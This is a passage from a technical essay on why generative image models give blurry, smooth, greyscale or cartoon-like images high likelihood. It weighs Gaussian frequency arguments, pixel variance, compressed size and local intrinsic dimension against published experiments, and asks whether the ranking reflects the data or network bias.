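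Noise has the opposite effect. White noise, which is independent from pixel to pixel, has the same average power at every frequency, and on average this power adds to that of the image. Noise of variance 0.0064 therefore lowers the log-density by an average of 0.0064/(2 × 0.01) = 0.32 nats per high-band coefficient, but only 0.0032 nats per low-band coefficient. The following table compares changes that affect the pixels by similar amounts.

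| Change to a typical image | Change in pixel variance | Change in log-density |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the high band | −1.0% | +768 nats |
| Shrink the low band to remove the same power | −1.0% | +8 nats |
| Add noise of variance 0.0064 | +1.3% | −496 nats |

The formula also fits the effects of brightness and contrast that Guth and colleagues measured. A uniform change in brightness alters only the zero-frequency coefficient of each colour channel, and a shift of one standard deviation from the average lowers the log-density by half a nat. A 10 per cent increase in contrast enlarges every coefficient and lowers the log-density by about 320 nats in an image of this size.

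The formula also helps explain why greyscale pictures in CIFAR-10 have high densities. The red, green and blue values of most photographs rise and fall together, so the waves that describe differences between colours have small variances. In a greyscale picture, the amplitudes of these waves are all zero.

The Gaussian model is a simplification, but it is useful in practice. Xiao and colleagues assume independent Gaussian coefficients, which they call a "second-moment approximation", to calculate when each frequency emerges from the noise as a diffusion model generates an image. They use the result to run the early steps at low resolution.

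### Corrupted photographs

Zimmermann, Schott and colleagues ran an early test on a neural network in *Score-Based Generative Classifiers* (2021). They trained a diffusion model on CIFAR-10 and classified each image by finding the label under which it was most likely. The model reached 3.11 bits per dimension and classified 95 per cent of the clean test images correctly. They then scored a random tenth of CIFAR-10-C, a benchmark of CIFAR-10 test images with many types of corruption at increasing strengths.

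For corruptions that remove high frequencies, such as blur, fog and JPEG compression, the likelihood rose as classification accuracy fell. White noise quickly lowered the likelihood. Zimmermann and colleagues suggested that the power-law spectrum of natural images caused this pattern, and that removing high frequencies would therefore raise the likelihood of any image.

For blur and noise, the results change in the direction the Gaussian formula predicts. Fog and JPEG compression are less clear, since fog adds a smooth layer and JPEG can add faint edges between its blocks. But the experiment did not vary the spectrum of the training images or compare the size of the changes with a Gaussian's predictions. Blurred images are also easier to compress and noisy ones harder, so an explanation based on image complexity would predict changes in the same direction.

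### Pixel variance and the noise test

Another explanation uses the variance of individual pixels and ignores spatial frequency. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, proposed it to explain why models trained on CIFAR-10 give SVHN digits a higher density. They approximated the log-density near the average image by a quadratic function. If the training data $p$ and another dataset $q$ have the same average image, the difference between their average log-densities is

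$$\mathbb{E}_q[\log p(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{p}[\log p(x)] \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{Tr}\!\left(H\,(\Sigma_q - \Sigma_{p})\right)$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the log-density at the average image, $\Sigma_q$ and $\Sigma_p$ are the covariance matrices of the two datasets, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. If the log-density falls away from the average image in every direction, a dataset that is less spread out scores higher.

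Nalisnick and colleagues evaluated the formula for a version of the flow model Glow whose Jacobian term is the same for every image. They also assumed that both covariance matrices were diagonal, which keeps the variance of each pixel value but drops the correlations between them. The formula then reduces to a weighted sum, over the three colour channels, of CIFAR-10's variance minus SVHN's. Summed over all positions, these differences are 12.3, 6.5 and 14.5. The weights are squares, so they can't be negative, and the formula predicts a higher density for SVHN regardless of what the network has learned.

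Several of their experiments were consistent with this. Averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained models left the gap almost unchanged. A model trained on ImageNet gave CIFAR-10 a modestly higher likelihood than ImageNet, and SVHN a much higher one, in line with the variances of the three datasets. A model trained on SVHN did not give CIFAR-10 a higher likelihood than SVHN, as expected, because CIFAR-10 has the larger variance. Moving all pixel values towards mid-grey, which reduces their variance, raised the likelihood of both CIFAR-10 and SVHN images.

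Greying shrinks every Fourier coefficient by the same factor, so the power spectrum explanation predicts this result too. The two explanations make different predictions when a change affects the frequencies unequally.

Lu and colleagues tested such a change in 2026. They added faint Gaussian noise to the SVHN test images and scored them with a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10. The model gave the noisy images lower density than CIFAR-10 images, although the noise barely changed their pixel variance, which rose from 0.05023 to 0.05027 and remained well below CIFAR-10's 0.06262. Based on pixel variance, SVHN should still have had the higher density.

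The size of the noise is uncertain. Lu and colleagues give its variance as 0.0064, but noise that strong would have raised the pixel variance to about 0.0566. The reported rise of 0.00004 matches a standard deviation of 0.0064, or about 1.6 grey levels out of 256. SVHN's variance stays below CIFAR-10's with either amount of noise, so the argument against pixel variance holds.

Lu and colleagues used a standard Glow model, in which the Jacobian term varies between images. Nalisnick and colleagues had noted that their final formula does not apply to such models. The test is therefore evidence against pixel variance as a general explanation, but not against the formula in the special case for which Nalisnick and colleagues derived it.

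#### Why the frequencies matter

The assumption of diagonal covariance matrices removed spatial frequency from the argument. Correlations between pixels determine how power is divided among frequencies, and a dataset of uncorrelated pixels with equal variances has a flat spectrum. If the log-density is the Gaussian one above, and the other dataset's waves are also uncorrelated, keeping the correlations turns the same second-order formula into

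$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{D}\left(1 - \frac{u_i}{v_i}\right)$$

where $u_i$ is the variance of coefficient $i$ in the other dataset and $v_i$ its variance in the training data. Pixel variance depends on the sum of the $u_i$, to which low frequencies contribute most. The density depends on the ratios $u_i/v_i$, in which a weak high frequency counts as much as a strong low one.

In the two-band example, suppose a second, simpler dataset has variances of 0.8 in the low band and 0.006 in the high band. The average log-density of its images is 461 nats above that of the training images. Adding noise of variance 0.0064 to the simpler images lowers their average by 496 nats, to 36 nats below the training images, though their pixel variance is still 19 per cent smaller than that of the training data. A frequency-by-frequency explanation is thus consistent with a reversal like the one Lu and colleagues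 found.

With realistic numbers, however, the effect is much too small to explain the gap of about one bit per dimension that Nalisnick and colleagues measured between SVHN and CIFAR-10. If CIFAR-10's pixel variance followed a power law with exponent 2 in each colour channel, noise with a standard deviation of 0.0064 would lower the log-likelihood by only about 0.002 bits per dimension. With an exponent of 3, it would lower it by about 0.01. Correlations between the colour channels would make the effect larger, but even a tenfold increase would leave it far smaller than the gap. Lu and colleagues did not give the size of the gap in their own model, but they concluded that an expansion around the average image is too coarse to describe real data. This calculation supports their conclusion, because it includes the correlations between pixels and still can't explain the measured gap.

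### Latent spaces

Many recent image generators run the diffusion process on a latent, a smaller grid of numbers that an encoder network computes from the picture and a decoder turns back into pixels. Xiao and colleagues found that the power spectra of latents in modern image and video models also fall rapidly with frequency. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Correcting Guided Diffusion Trajectories with Spectral Alignment*, describe the spectrum as a power law plus a constant and estimate its coefficients separately for the latent space of each model they study.

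The algebra for a filter that shrinks coefficients is the same for latents as for pixels, so weakening the high frequencies of a latent should raise its density. A constant term in the spectrum puts a lower limit on the variance of the finest coefficients, so noise there lowers the density less than it would under a pure power law. The constant does not change the expected gain in log-density from setting a coefficient to zero, which is always half a nat.

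Karczewski and colleagues steered Stable Diffusion v2.1, a latent diffusion model, towards high-density samples. Although their prompts asked for photographs, they obtained blurry or cartoon-like pictures with much less detail than the model's ordinary samples. The general pattern therefore probably carries over to latent diffusion models, though blurring a set of photographs and scoring their latents would provide stronger evidence.

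A density over latents also differs from a density over pictures, because the decoder stretches some regions of latent space more than others. Converting one into the other would require correcting for this. Blurring a picture also may not act on its latent as a simple low-pass filter. The two densities should therefore rank pictures similarly, but not necessarily identically.

### Where the Gaussian fails

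The Gaussian predicts the direction of most effects correctly but strictly limits their size. Averaged over the training data, each coefficient contributes exactly half a nat to the first sum. The densest possible image, with every coefficient at zero, therefore has a log-density only half a nat (0.72 bits) per dimension above the average. This holds for any Gaussian with the same mean and variances as the data, even if the data are not Gaussian.

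Neural networks far exceed this limit. The Glow model of Nalisnick and colleagues needed an average of 3.46 bits per dimension for CIFAR-10 images, but only 0.589 for a uniform grey image. This difference of 2.87 bits is about four times the Gaussian maximum. The same model needed 15.8 bits for random noise, but a Gaussian can match a density that low because its density has no lower limit.

The Gaussian model also underestimates how much log-density varies among ordinary images. The log-density of a sample from a 3,072-dimensional Gaussian is a sum of thousands of independent terms whose fluctuations largely cancel, so its standard deviation is only $\sqrt{3072/2}$, or about 39 nats, which is 0.018 bits per dimension. For ordinary samples from two CIFAR-10 diffusion models, Karczewski and colleagues measured standard deviations between 0.41 and 0.49 bits per dimension, more than 20 times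 as large.

Real photographs are not samples from a Gaussian, so their scores under a Gaussian density would vary more than those of Gaussian samples. Gravel would score far below sky, because many of its high-frequency coefficients are larger than average. But the scores would be capped just above the average, with a long tail of low densities, whereas Guth and colleagues found the long tail at the high-density end.

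In some image models, blending two photographs lowers the density, whereas a Gaussian predicts an increase. Under a Gaussian, the log-density along a straight line between any two images is a downward-curving parabola, so the log-density of the halfway blend is always higher than the average of the two images' log-densities. For two typical, unrelated CIFAR-sized images, the expected gain is 768 nats. Zimmermann and colleagues blended 500 pairs of CIFAR-10 images in 24 proportions and found that the curve generally bends the other way, with blends less dense than the originals. An earlier study by other researchers had found the Gaussian-like shape, so the result depends on the model. Guth and colleagues also found that blending lowered the density of all but the least dense photographs.

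The Gaussian formula also doesn't depend on how the waves line up. Shifting every wave in a portrait by a random amount would turn it into a cloudy texture but leave the squared strengths of the waves, and hence the Gaussian density, unchanged. Real densities depend on more than these strengths, since Guth and colleagues found that images with sparse wavelet coefficients tend to have higher density.

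#### Variances that differ between regions

These failures have the same cause. Photographs have both smooth regions, with almost no fine detail, and textured regions, with strong fine detail. Hepburn and colleagues note that classical image models of the 1990s and 2000s used heavy-tailed distributions for wavelet-like coefficients, in which most values are near zero and a few are very large. A mixture of narrow and wide Gaussians has this shape.

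Return to the high band of the example, with its average variance of 0.01. Suppose that half of its coefficients come from smooth regions with variance 0.0001 and the other half from textured regions with variance 0.0199. A model that can tell the two kinds of region apart, for instance from the surrounding pixels, gives a typical smooth coefficient a log-density higher than that of a typical textured one by

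$$\frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{0.0199}{0.0001} \approx 2.65 \text{ nats}$$

or about 3.8 bits. The single Gaussian could give it an advantage of at most half a nat over the average. The extra density comes from the term $-\tfrac{1}{2}\ln(2\pi v_i)$, which was the same for every image under the single Gaussian but now depends on the content of the image.

With separate variances, noise also lowers the density of smooth regions far more. Noise of variance 0.0064 hides a region's smoothness. Even if the model then scores the region as textured, the noise lowers its log-density by about 2.3 nats per coefficient, compared with 0.32 under the single Gaussian. This makes a reversal like the one in the SVHN test much easier to explain, because most of an SVHN picture is smooth.

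## The complexity explanation: compressed size and local dimension

Smooth regions gain density because a few numbers predict most of their pixels, while textured regions need new information everywhere. Giving each region its own variance captures this only for waves. Two broader measures, both closely tied to density, are the number of bits needed to store an image and the number of ways the image could change slightly and still be plausible.

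### Probability as code length

A lossless compressor turns each image into a string of bits from which a decoder can rebuild it exactly. If the decoder can always tell where a string ends, the lengths $L(x)$ satisfy Kraft's inequality:

$$\sum_x 2^{-L(x)} \leq 1$$

The quantities $2^{-L(x)}$ therefore behave like probabilities, so any compressor is also a probability model. *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues, 2019) treats ordinary image compressors this way. Conversely, any model whose probabilities $Q(x)$ add up to one has a corresponding code that uses less than one bit more than $-\log_2 Q(x)$ for each image. An image's negative log-likelihood in bits is therefore within one bit of its file size under that code.

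At most $2^k$ images can have a probability of $2^{-k}$ or more, since otherwise the total would exceed one. Only small groups of images can therefore have high probability. There are about 17 million flat-colour pictures, one for each combination of red, green and blue, so 24 bits are enough to specify one. There are far more pictures of gravel, because every pebble can vary, so nearly all of them must have a tiny probability. Guth and colleagues estimate an average of 4.20 bits per pixel for 64 by 64 greyscale photographs, which corresponds to about $10^{5,180}$ photographs among $10^{9,860}$ possible pictures.

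Counting shows only that simple images can have a high probability. A model of faces could give a flat grey picture almost none. But a model can include simple images and still compress its training images almost as well. Suppose a model of CIFAR-10 moves one thousandth of its probability to the flat-colour pictures, spread evenly among them. Encoding the average training image then takes at most 0.0014 more bits. Each flat-colour picture takes at most 34 bits, 24 for the colour and 10 for the factor of one thousand, compared with 9,216 bits for an average CIFAR-10 image under the best model of van den Oord and colleagues. The same adjustment works for any short code, so a model that compresses every kind of image nearly as well as a general-purpose code must give high probability to all images with short descriptions, including ones not in its training data.

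Real networks fall well short of that ideal. The Glow model of Nalisnick and colleagues assigned a uniform grey image 0.589 bits per dimension, or about 1,800 bits in total, which is over fifty times the 34 bits above.

### Kolmogorov complexity and compressed files

The length of an image's code depends on which code is used, and Kolmogorov complexity is an attempt to remove that dependence. It is the length of the shortest computer program that prints the image and stops. *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* defines it as the minimum number of bits from which a message can effectively be reconstructed. Switching to another programming language changes the length by at most a constant, the size of a translator between the two languages.

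No program can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of every image. If one could, a slightly longer program could go through all possible images in order until it found one with a complexity above a billion bits, and print it. That program would be a description of the image far shorter than a billion bits, which is a contradiction.

A compressed file gives an upper bound on an image's complexity, because the file and its decoder together form a program that prints the image. The true complexity can be much lower. For example, a PNG encoder can't compress a 32 by 32 colour picture filled with the output of a pseudo-random number generator much below the raw 24,576 bits, but a few lines of code and the generator's starting value would reproduce it exactly. Ordinary JPEG compression discards information, so the file size bounds the complexity of the decoded picture, not of the original. Serrà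 and colleagues used the lossless formats PNG, JPEG2000 and FLIF.

Kolmogorov complexity also differs from the code length under a trained model. *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* gives the example of a source that emits only two messages. However intricate the messages are, the source's entropy, the average number of bits per message under the best code, is at most one bit. Likewise, a model that had memorized two photographs of gravel could give each a probability of one half, and so a code of one bit. Detailed images therefore need many bits only under a model that spreads its probability over many possible details. Guth and colleagues' networks did so when they had enough training images, since two networks trained on separate photographs gave nearly identical densities. The survey *Algorithmic information theory* (2008) explains that the two notions do agree on average,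 since entropy approximately equals expected Kolmogorov complexity.

### Density and file size in controlled tests

Serrà and colleagues trained Glow and PixelCNN++ on CIFAR-10 and scored twelve image collections. Constant-colour images had the highest likelihoods, followed by greyscale characters, digits and clothing on empty black backgrounds, and random noise had the lowest. Across the collections, the correlation between log-likelihood and compressed size was below −0.9 with every compressor they used. For models trained on greyscale clothing pictures, it was below −0.75. Pooling blank pictures with noise widens the range and strengthens the correlation, as in the 97 per cent PNG result for blurred portraits.

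Serrà and colleagues also varied complexity directly. They started with random noise and replaced each square block of pixels with its average, using blocks from 1 to 32 pixels wide. Log-likelihood rose steadily with block size. They attribute the rise to lower complexity, but averaging also lowers contrast. Pixel values drawn evenly from 0 to 255 have a standard deviation of about 74 grey levels, while the averages of 16 by 16 blocks have one of less than 5. Lower contrast raises density on its own, so the experiment can't separate the two causes.

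Osada, Takahashi and Nishide (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood of Normalizing Flow and Image Complexity*, examined which parts of a normalizing flow's likelihood are higher for simple images. They made CIFAR-10 images simpler by pooling and more complex by adding noise, then scored these images and pooled noise with five flows trained on CIFAR-10. In all ten combinations of flow and image set, simpler images mapped closer to the origin of the noise space, where the Gaussian density is highest. Three of the flows have a Jacobian term that varies between images, and in those the term also rose as images became simpler, so both parts of the log-likelihood favoured simple images.

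Osada and colleagues propose an inequality that links an image's complexity to the probability of a small ball around its point in noise space. They derive it analytically only for Gaussian data and base it on experimental observations in other cases. Their results are stronger evidence that the pattern holds in five architectures than of what causes it.

### Local dimension

Compressed size measures an image as a whole, while local dimension counts the independent directions in which the image can change slightly and stay plausible. *A Geometric View of Data Complexity* (Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, 2024) illustrates local dimension with handwritten digits. A 1 can vary mainly in its tilt, while an 8 can also vary in the relative size of its loops. Real digits have many more directions of variation. *Intrinsic Dimension Estimation for Radio Galaxy Zoo using Diffusion Models* (2025) cites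 estimates of 66 for the digit 1 and 152 for the digit 9, in 784-pixel images.

Suppose that the plausible images near $x$ form a flat sheet with $d$ dimensions inside the $D$-dimensional space of all images. A sheet has no volume, so its density in the full space is infinite. Adding a little Gaussian noise of standard deviation $s$ to every pixel value gives the sheet some thickness and makes the density finite. If $\rho$ is the probability per unit area of the sheet, the density at $x$ is

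$$p_s(x) = \int_{\text{sheet}} \rho\,(2\pi s^2)^{-D/2}\, e^{-\|x-x_0\|^2/2s^2}\,dx_0 = \rho\,(2\pi s^2)^{-(D-d)/2}$$

The integral over the sheet contributes a factor of $(2\pi s^2)^{d/2}$, which cancels the noise along the sheet and leaves only the noise in the $D-d$ directions that point away from it. In each of those directions, all the probability lies within about $s$ of the sheet, so a thin sheet has a high density.

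Let pixel values run from 0 to 1 and let the noise be one grey level, $s = 1/256$. Each direction removed from the sheet then raises the log-density by

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\ln(2\pi s^2) \approx 4.6 \text{ nats}$$

In an image with 3,072 values, having 100 fewer directions raises the log-density by about 463 nats, or 0.22 bits per dimension. The gap of about one bit per dimension between SVHN and CIFAR-10 would require about 460 fewer directions, or 15 per cent of the total. For the digits, the 86-direction difference between a 1 and a 9 corresponds to about 0.73 bits per dimension. This agrees with Krusinga and colleagues, who found that the densest digits were all 1s.

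The calculation holds $\rho$ fixed, which is correct only if images were spread evenly over a full unit of brightness along the removed direction. If their spread was narrower, probability was already concentrated, so removing the direction raises the density less. For a Gaussian spread with standard deviation 0.1, the density at the centre rises by a factor of 0.1/s = 25.6, or 3.2 nats. The gain still grows without limit as the noise shrinks, whereas under a single Gaussian, removing a coefficient never gains more than half a nat on average.

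Local dimension also affects density far more than how common a type of image is. Guth and colleagues point out that, in high dimensions, density depends mainly on the volume an image type occupies and only weakly on its frequency. Making a type of image a thousand times rarer lowers its log-density by 6.9 nats, which reducing its local dimension by one and a half would offset.

*A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, 2024) shows the same trade-off in three dimensions. The model has two well-separated Gaussian clusters. The common one has width $\sigma$ in two directions and thickness $\varepsilon$ in the third. The rare one contains a tiny fraction $\delta$ of the probability, and has width $\sigma$ in one direction and thickness $\varepsilon$ in the other two. The centre of the rare cluster is denser than the centre of the common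 one whenever $\varepsilon < \sigma\delta$. If $\sigma = 1$, $\varepsilon = 0.0001$ and $\delta = 0.001$, it is about ten times denser, although only one sample in a thousand comes from the rare cluster.

### Estimating the dimension from noise

The formula can also be used to measure $d$. When the noise is small, the log-density at $x$ equals $-(D-d)\ln s$ plus a nearly constant term, so its slope against $\ln s$ is $d - D$. For an image with 3,072 values and 1,000 free directions, doubling the noise lowers the log-density by about 1,436 nats. An earlier method trained several normalizing flows on data with different amounts of noise and fitted a line through their log-densities. Kamkari and colleagues observed that a single diffusion model already covers every noise level, and derived a formula for the slope at one level, which gives an estimator they call FLIPD.

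They proved that it converges to the right answer for flat sheets. *On Convolutions, Intrinsic Dimension, and Diffusion Models* (Leung, Hosseinzadeh and Loaiza-Ganem, 2025) extended the proof to curved sheets, which are more realistic. Both results describe what happens as the noise goes to zero. *Minimax Rate for Diffusion-Guided Local Intrinsic Dimension Estimation based on Fokker-Planck Equation* (2026) bounds the error at a finite noise level.

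The noise level matters because dimension depends on scale. Kamkari and colleagues tested FLIPD on the surface of a thin doughnut. With little noise the estimate was 2, the dimension of a surface, and with more noise it fell to 1, because a thin doughnut looks like a circle from far away. On photographs, FLIPD also depended on the type of network, and the group's automatic method for choosing the noise level failed with U-Nets, the standard networks for image diffusion.

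FLIPD's ranking of images was more dependable. On random subsets of 4,096 images, the Spearman correlation between FLIPD and PNG size was 0.82 for CIFAR-10, 0.88 for SVHN, 0.84 for handwritten digits and 0.88 for clothing pictures. Two estimators based on distances between images reached at most 0.44. Images with high FLIPD estimates had more detail and texture.

### Effective dimension and density

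Guth and colleagues define a dimension that applies at any noise level and does not assume a sheet. They add noise of variance $t$ to an image $x$ to get $y$, and measure how far the best possible denoiser's output lies from $x$ on average:

$$d_{\text{eff}}(x,t) = \frac{1}{t}\,\mathbb{E}_y\!\left[\,\|x - \mathbb{E}[x \mid y]\|^2 \;\middle|\; x\right]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}[x \mid y]$ is the denoiser's output, the average of all the images that could have produced $y$. If plausible images form a flat sheet, the denoiser can remove the noise that points away from the sheet, since no plausible image lies there. It cannot remove the noise along the sheet, because that noise changes one plausible image into another. Each direction along the sheet leaves an error of $t$, so dividing the total error by $t$ gives the number of directions. If a 4,096-pixel image has a remaining error of a quarter of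 $t$ per pixel, its effective dimension is 1,024. Yeats, Jacobson and colleagues (2025) prove in *A Connection Between Score Matching and Local Intrinsic Dimension* that local dimension is a lower bound on the denoising loss used to train diffusion models. They found that the loss is a competitive estimator of local dimension, including on Stable Diffusion 3.5.

Guth and colleagues computed effective dimension for their example photographs over a wide range of noise levels. High-density images had lower-dimensional neighbourhoods even when the noise was small, and low-density images had nearly full-dimensional neighbourhoods even when the noise was fairly large. For noise variances between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-2}$, almost every dimension from 0 to 4,096 occurred among the images. This conflicts with the idea that all photographs lie on one thin sheet of fixed dimension.

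Density and effective dimension are also linked by an exact formula, which Guth and colleagues adapt from earlier work on diffusion models:

$$\log p(x) = C + \int_0^{t_{\max}} \left(D - d_{\text{eff}}(x,t)\right)\frac{dt}{2t}$$

When $t_{\max}$ is very large, $C$ is the same for every image. An image's log-density is then a constant plus its number of missing directions, integrated over the logarithm of the noise standard deviation. If one image has 100 fewer effective directions than another at every noise standard deviation between 1/256 and 1, and the same number at all other levels, its log-density is higher by $100 \ln 256$ nats (about 555), which is exactly 800 bits. A simple code would save the same 800 bits, because recording a position along one direction to the nearest of 256 grey levels takes 8 bits.

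For a model's density, code length and local dimension are two ways of computing the same quantity. Consistent with the formula, *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) reports that image complexity strongly affects the low-noise terms of a diffusion model's likelihood bound, where fine texture makes a difference to the denoiser.

The formula also accounts for the wide range of densities that Guth and colleagues measured. If two images differed in local dimension by all 4,096 directions across the study's full range of noise variances, $10^{-9}$ to $10^{-2}$, their log-densities would differ by about 8.1 nats per pixel. The measured gap between the highest-density and lowest-density photographs was 34.4 decibels per dimension, or 7.9 nats per pixel. But about 4.8 of those 8.1 nats come from noise smaller than one grey level. A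 code for whole-number pixels can't save any bits at those scales, so part of the density range has no counterpart in file size.

### When density and FLIPD disagree

Karczewski and colleagues attribute the high density of blurry and cartoon-like images to their low local dimension, and support this by using PNG size as a stand-in for dimension. Their paper *Devil is in the Details* tests that link on EDM2, a latent diffusion model trained on 512 by 512 ImageNet photographs. Negative log-density had a correlation of up to 84 per cent with the PNG size of the decoded picture, while FLIPD's correlation reached only 29 per cent. The correlation for density was strongest when the noise in the latent had a standard deviation about 0.6 times the scale of the signal.

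The low figure is hard to reconcile with the 0.82 to 0.88 that Kamkari and colleagues found, but the two tests differ. Kamkari and colleagues used small images and diffusion models that work directly on pixels, whereas EDM2 works on latents, which keep only some of the fine detail that determines a PNG's size. FLIPD is also a slope at a single noise level, while the log-density adds up missing directions over every level above the one at which it is computed. A single-level estimate should be noisier, and it misses detail at other scales.

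PNG size is also an imperfect measure of local dimension, which depends on which other images are plausible. If a collection contained only one intricate wallpaper pattern at different brightnesses, every picture would have a large PNG file and a local dimension of one. When Kamkari and colleagues ordered photographs by FLIPD in Stable Diffusion's latent space, the order reflected the complexity of the content more than low-level details such as colouring, unlike the order by PNG size. An estimate of local dimension might therefore correlate weakly with PNG size because it measures a different kind of complexity, not because it is inaccurate. The EDM2 result shows that density predicts file size better than the estimated dimension does in that model, but not which of the two better tracks the true dimension, which is unknown for photographs.

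### Cartoons and spatial frequency

Cartoons distinguish complexity from spatial frequency, because they have sharp outlines but little detail. When Karczewski and colleagues steered the portrait model towards high density, as they did with Stable Diffusion, some of the samples looked like cartoons, although its training collection contained none. Steering from a noisier starting point, which tends to produce cartoons, gave an average of −2.58 bits per dimension, against 1.01 for ordinary samples. (A negative value means that the density forms peaks narrower than one grey level.)

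The difference of 3.59 bits per dimension is about five times the 0.72 bits that a single Gaussian allows. Even that limit applies only to an image with no waves, and a cartoon has many. The power of a simple shape with a sharp outline falls roughly as $1/f^3$ at high frequencies, which is within the usual range for photographs. Blur makes power fall far faster. If density depended only on frequency, a cartoon with normal contrast would have little advantage over a photograph.

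Local dimension explains the higher density of simple images more easily. Nine numbers describe a coloured disc on a plain background: two for its position, one for its radius and three for each colour. Making the outline sharp doesn't add to the count. A photograph of a pebble on sand has a similar outline but needs many more numbers, because every grain of sand can vary.

The Gaussian formula is a special case of the dimension formula. For a wave of variance $v$, the best denoiser's average error counts as $v/(v+t)$ of a direction, so the effective dimension of a typical image is roughly the number of waves stronger than the noise. Setting the wave to zero lowers its count to $v^2/(v+t)^2$. The difference is significant only when $t$ is close to $v$, and integrating it over all noise levels gives exactly half a nat, as before. In a model that detects smooth regions, a wave in such a region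 stops counting once the noise exceeds the region's own small variance. The log-density therefore gains $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln(v_{\text{textured}}/v_{\text{smooth}})$, the same expression that gave 2.65 nats per coefficient in the example with separate variances. Fine waves are still the easiest directions to lose because they are the weakest.

Blur lowers the effective dimension at any realistic noise level, although the number of directions stays the same. A Gaussian blur shrinks every wave but sets none to zero, so different photographs still give different blurred copies. After a blur two pixels wide, only about 22 per cent of the waves keep more than 1/256 of their original strength, and the rest are nearly invisible at a resolution of one grey level.

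For photographs, both explanations therefore predict that blur raises density, but for drawings their predictions differ. Describing a blurred disc on a plain background takes at least as many numbers as describing a sharp one, and the blurred disc's PNG file is usually larger because the pixels along its edge take many intermediate values. The complexity explanation therefore doesn't predict a higher density for the blurred disc, whereas the Gaussian formula always does.

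Karczewski and colleagues blurred only photographs, but their steered samples allow a rough comparison between cartoons and blurry pictures. With the portrait model, starting from less noise, which tends to produce blurry pictures instead of cartoons, gave an even higher density, at −4.01 bits per dimension. With the ImageNet model, the noisier start gave the higher density, averaging −2.74 bits per dimension compared with −2.10 for the less noisy one. These are different pictures with different amounts of content, so they can't show whether blurring a given drawing would raise its density.

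## Does the ranking come from the data or from the network?

An accurate model of photographs could rank smooth pictures above detailed ones because smooth pictures are simpler, but that doesn't show that existing models are accurate. One view is that blank skies have a higher density than gravel in the distribution that photographs come from, so any good estimate will rank them higher. The other is that the ranking comes from the networks' design and training and would appear whatever the true densities were.

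The ranking always depends partly on the network. A training set is a finite list of images, and the density that fits it best is a set of infinitely narrow spikes on those images, with zero everywhere else. *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson) points out that this solution would not generalize even to test images from the same collection. *First Learn, Then Memorize* (Urfin, Bonnaire and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem for diffusion models, where a network that fully minimized its training loss would only reproduce its training images. Real networks fit the training set far less closely than this, so the density of an unseen image depends on how the network fills the space between the training images.

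A network's inductive bias is the set of tendencies that govern which function it learns. *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* (2026) attributes these tendencies to the architecture, which determines the functions the network can represent, and the optimizer, which selects one of them.

The data constrain the density far more for some images than for others. The training set contains many images similar to a new photograph from the same source, but none similar to a heavily blurred portrait if the network trained only on sharp images.

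### Networks trained on separate halves of the data

In *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023) tested how much a model depends on its particular training images. They trained denoising networks in pairs, using different portraits for each network in a pair, and then generated an image from each network starting from the same noise. With 100 training images or fewer, each network produced near-copies of its own training images. With 100,000 each, the two networks generated nearly identical faces that resembled nothing in either training set.

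Guth and colleagues applied the test to densities and got the near-perfect agreement at 100,000 images described earlier. They put the remaining error at about 0.1 decibels per dimension, while photographs typically differ by about 10 decibels per dimension. For a picture of 4,096 pixels, that error changes the density by a factor of $10^{41}$, but the densities of two photographs 10 decibels per dimension apart differ by a factor of $10^{4,096}$, so the error is too small to change their order.

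The two networks could still share an error. Guth and colleagues acknowledge this and add that a direct check would need the true density, which is available only for synthetic data. They take their model's good average score on test photographs as a sign that the bias is small.

#### What a good average score can establish

A short calculation shows which errors are possible on real photographs. Let $p$ be the true density and $q$ the density under any properly normalized model. Averaged over real photographs, the ratio of the two is

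$$\mathbb{E}_{p}\!\left[\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\right] = \int_{p>0} q(x)\,dx \;\leq\; 1$$

The chance that a normalized model gives a real photograph more than $K$ times its true density is at most $1/K$. So at most one photograph in a million gets more than a million times its true density, and for a CIFAR-10 picture a factor of a million is only 0.0065 bits per dimension. When the model gives a smooth test photograph a very high density, the true density is almost certainly about that high or higher.

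If models rank real photographs in the wrong order, they must be understating the density of detailed ones. The understatement would have to be large. In the scores of Guth and colleagues, the middle 80 per cent of photographs span about 10 decibels per dimension, or 3.3 bits per pixel, so errors of a few tenths of a bit would leave most of the order intact. Errors of several bits would mean that photographs of gravel, for example, contain a great deal of regularity that every current network fails to capture. This is possible, since nobody knows the true average density of photographs, but it seems unlikely to me that all the model families would miss the same regularity.

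The calculation covers only pictures drawn from the true distribution. It sets no limit on the density of blurred portraits or other pictures that the distribution does not produce. It also requires exact normalization. Flows and autoregressive models meet this requirement, but Guth and colleagues can guarantee only approximate normalization for their model.

#### Where the network's own bias is visible

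Kadkhodaie and colleagues also trained networks on synthetic pictures for which they knew the best possible denoiser. One set contained discs that varied in horizontal and vertical position, size, foreground brightness and background brightness. These pictures have a local dimension of five, so the best denoiser leaves weak noise in only five directions. The trained network left noise in those five directions but also left some in others, as ripples along the disc's edge and across its background. The number of extra directions grew as the noise became weaker.

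In the dimension formula, every extra direction lowers the log-density. The network's bias would therefore make a density computed from its errors too low for the discs, which are very simple images. However, the training set contained only discs, so the experiment does not show how the same bias would affect a ranking of simple and complex photographs.

For another dataset, Kadkhodaie and colleagues scrambled the pixels of every portrait in the same way. Rearranging pixels does not change volumes, so each scrambled face has exactly the same true density as the original. But the network denoised the scrambled faces much worse, because its convolutions combine neighbouring pixels and the scrambling had separated them. How closely a network approaches the true density therefore depends on its architecture. The same scrambling could test the ranking. If a network trained on scrambled photographs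 ranked them in the usual order, locality in the architecture could not be the cause.

### Retraining on the least dense images

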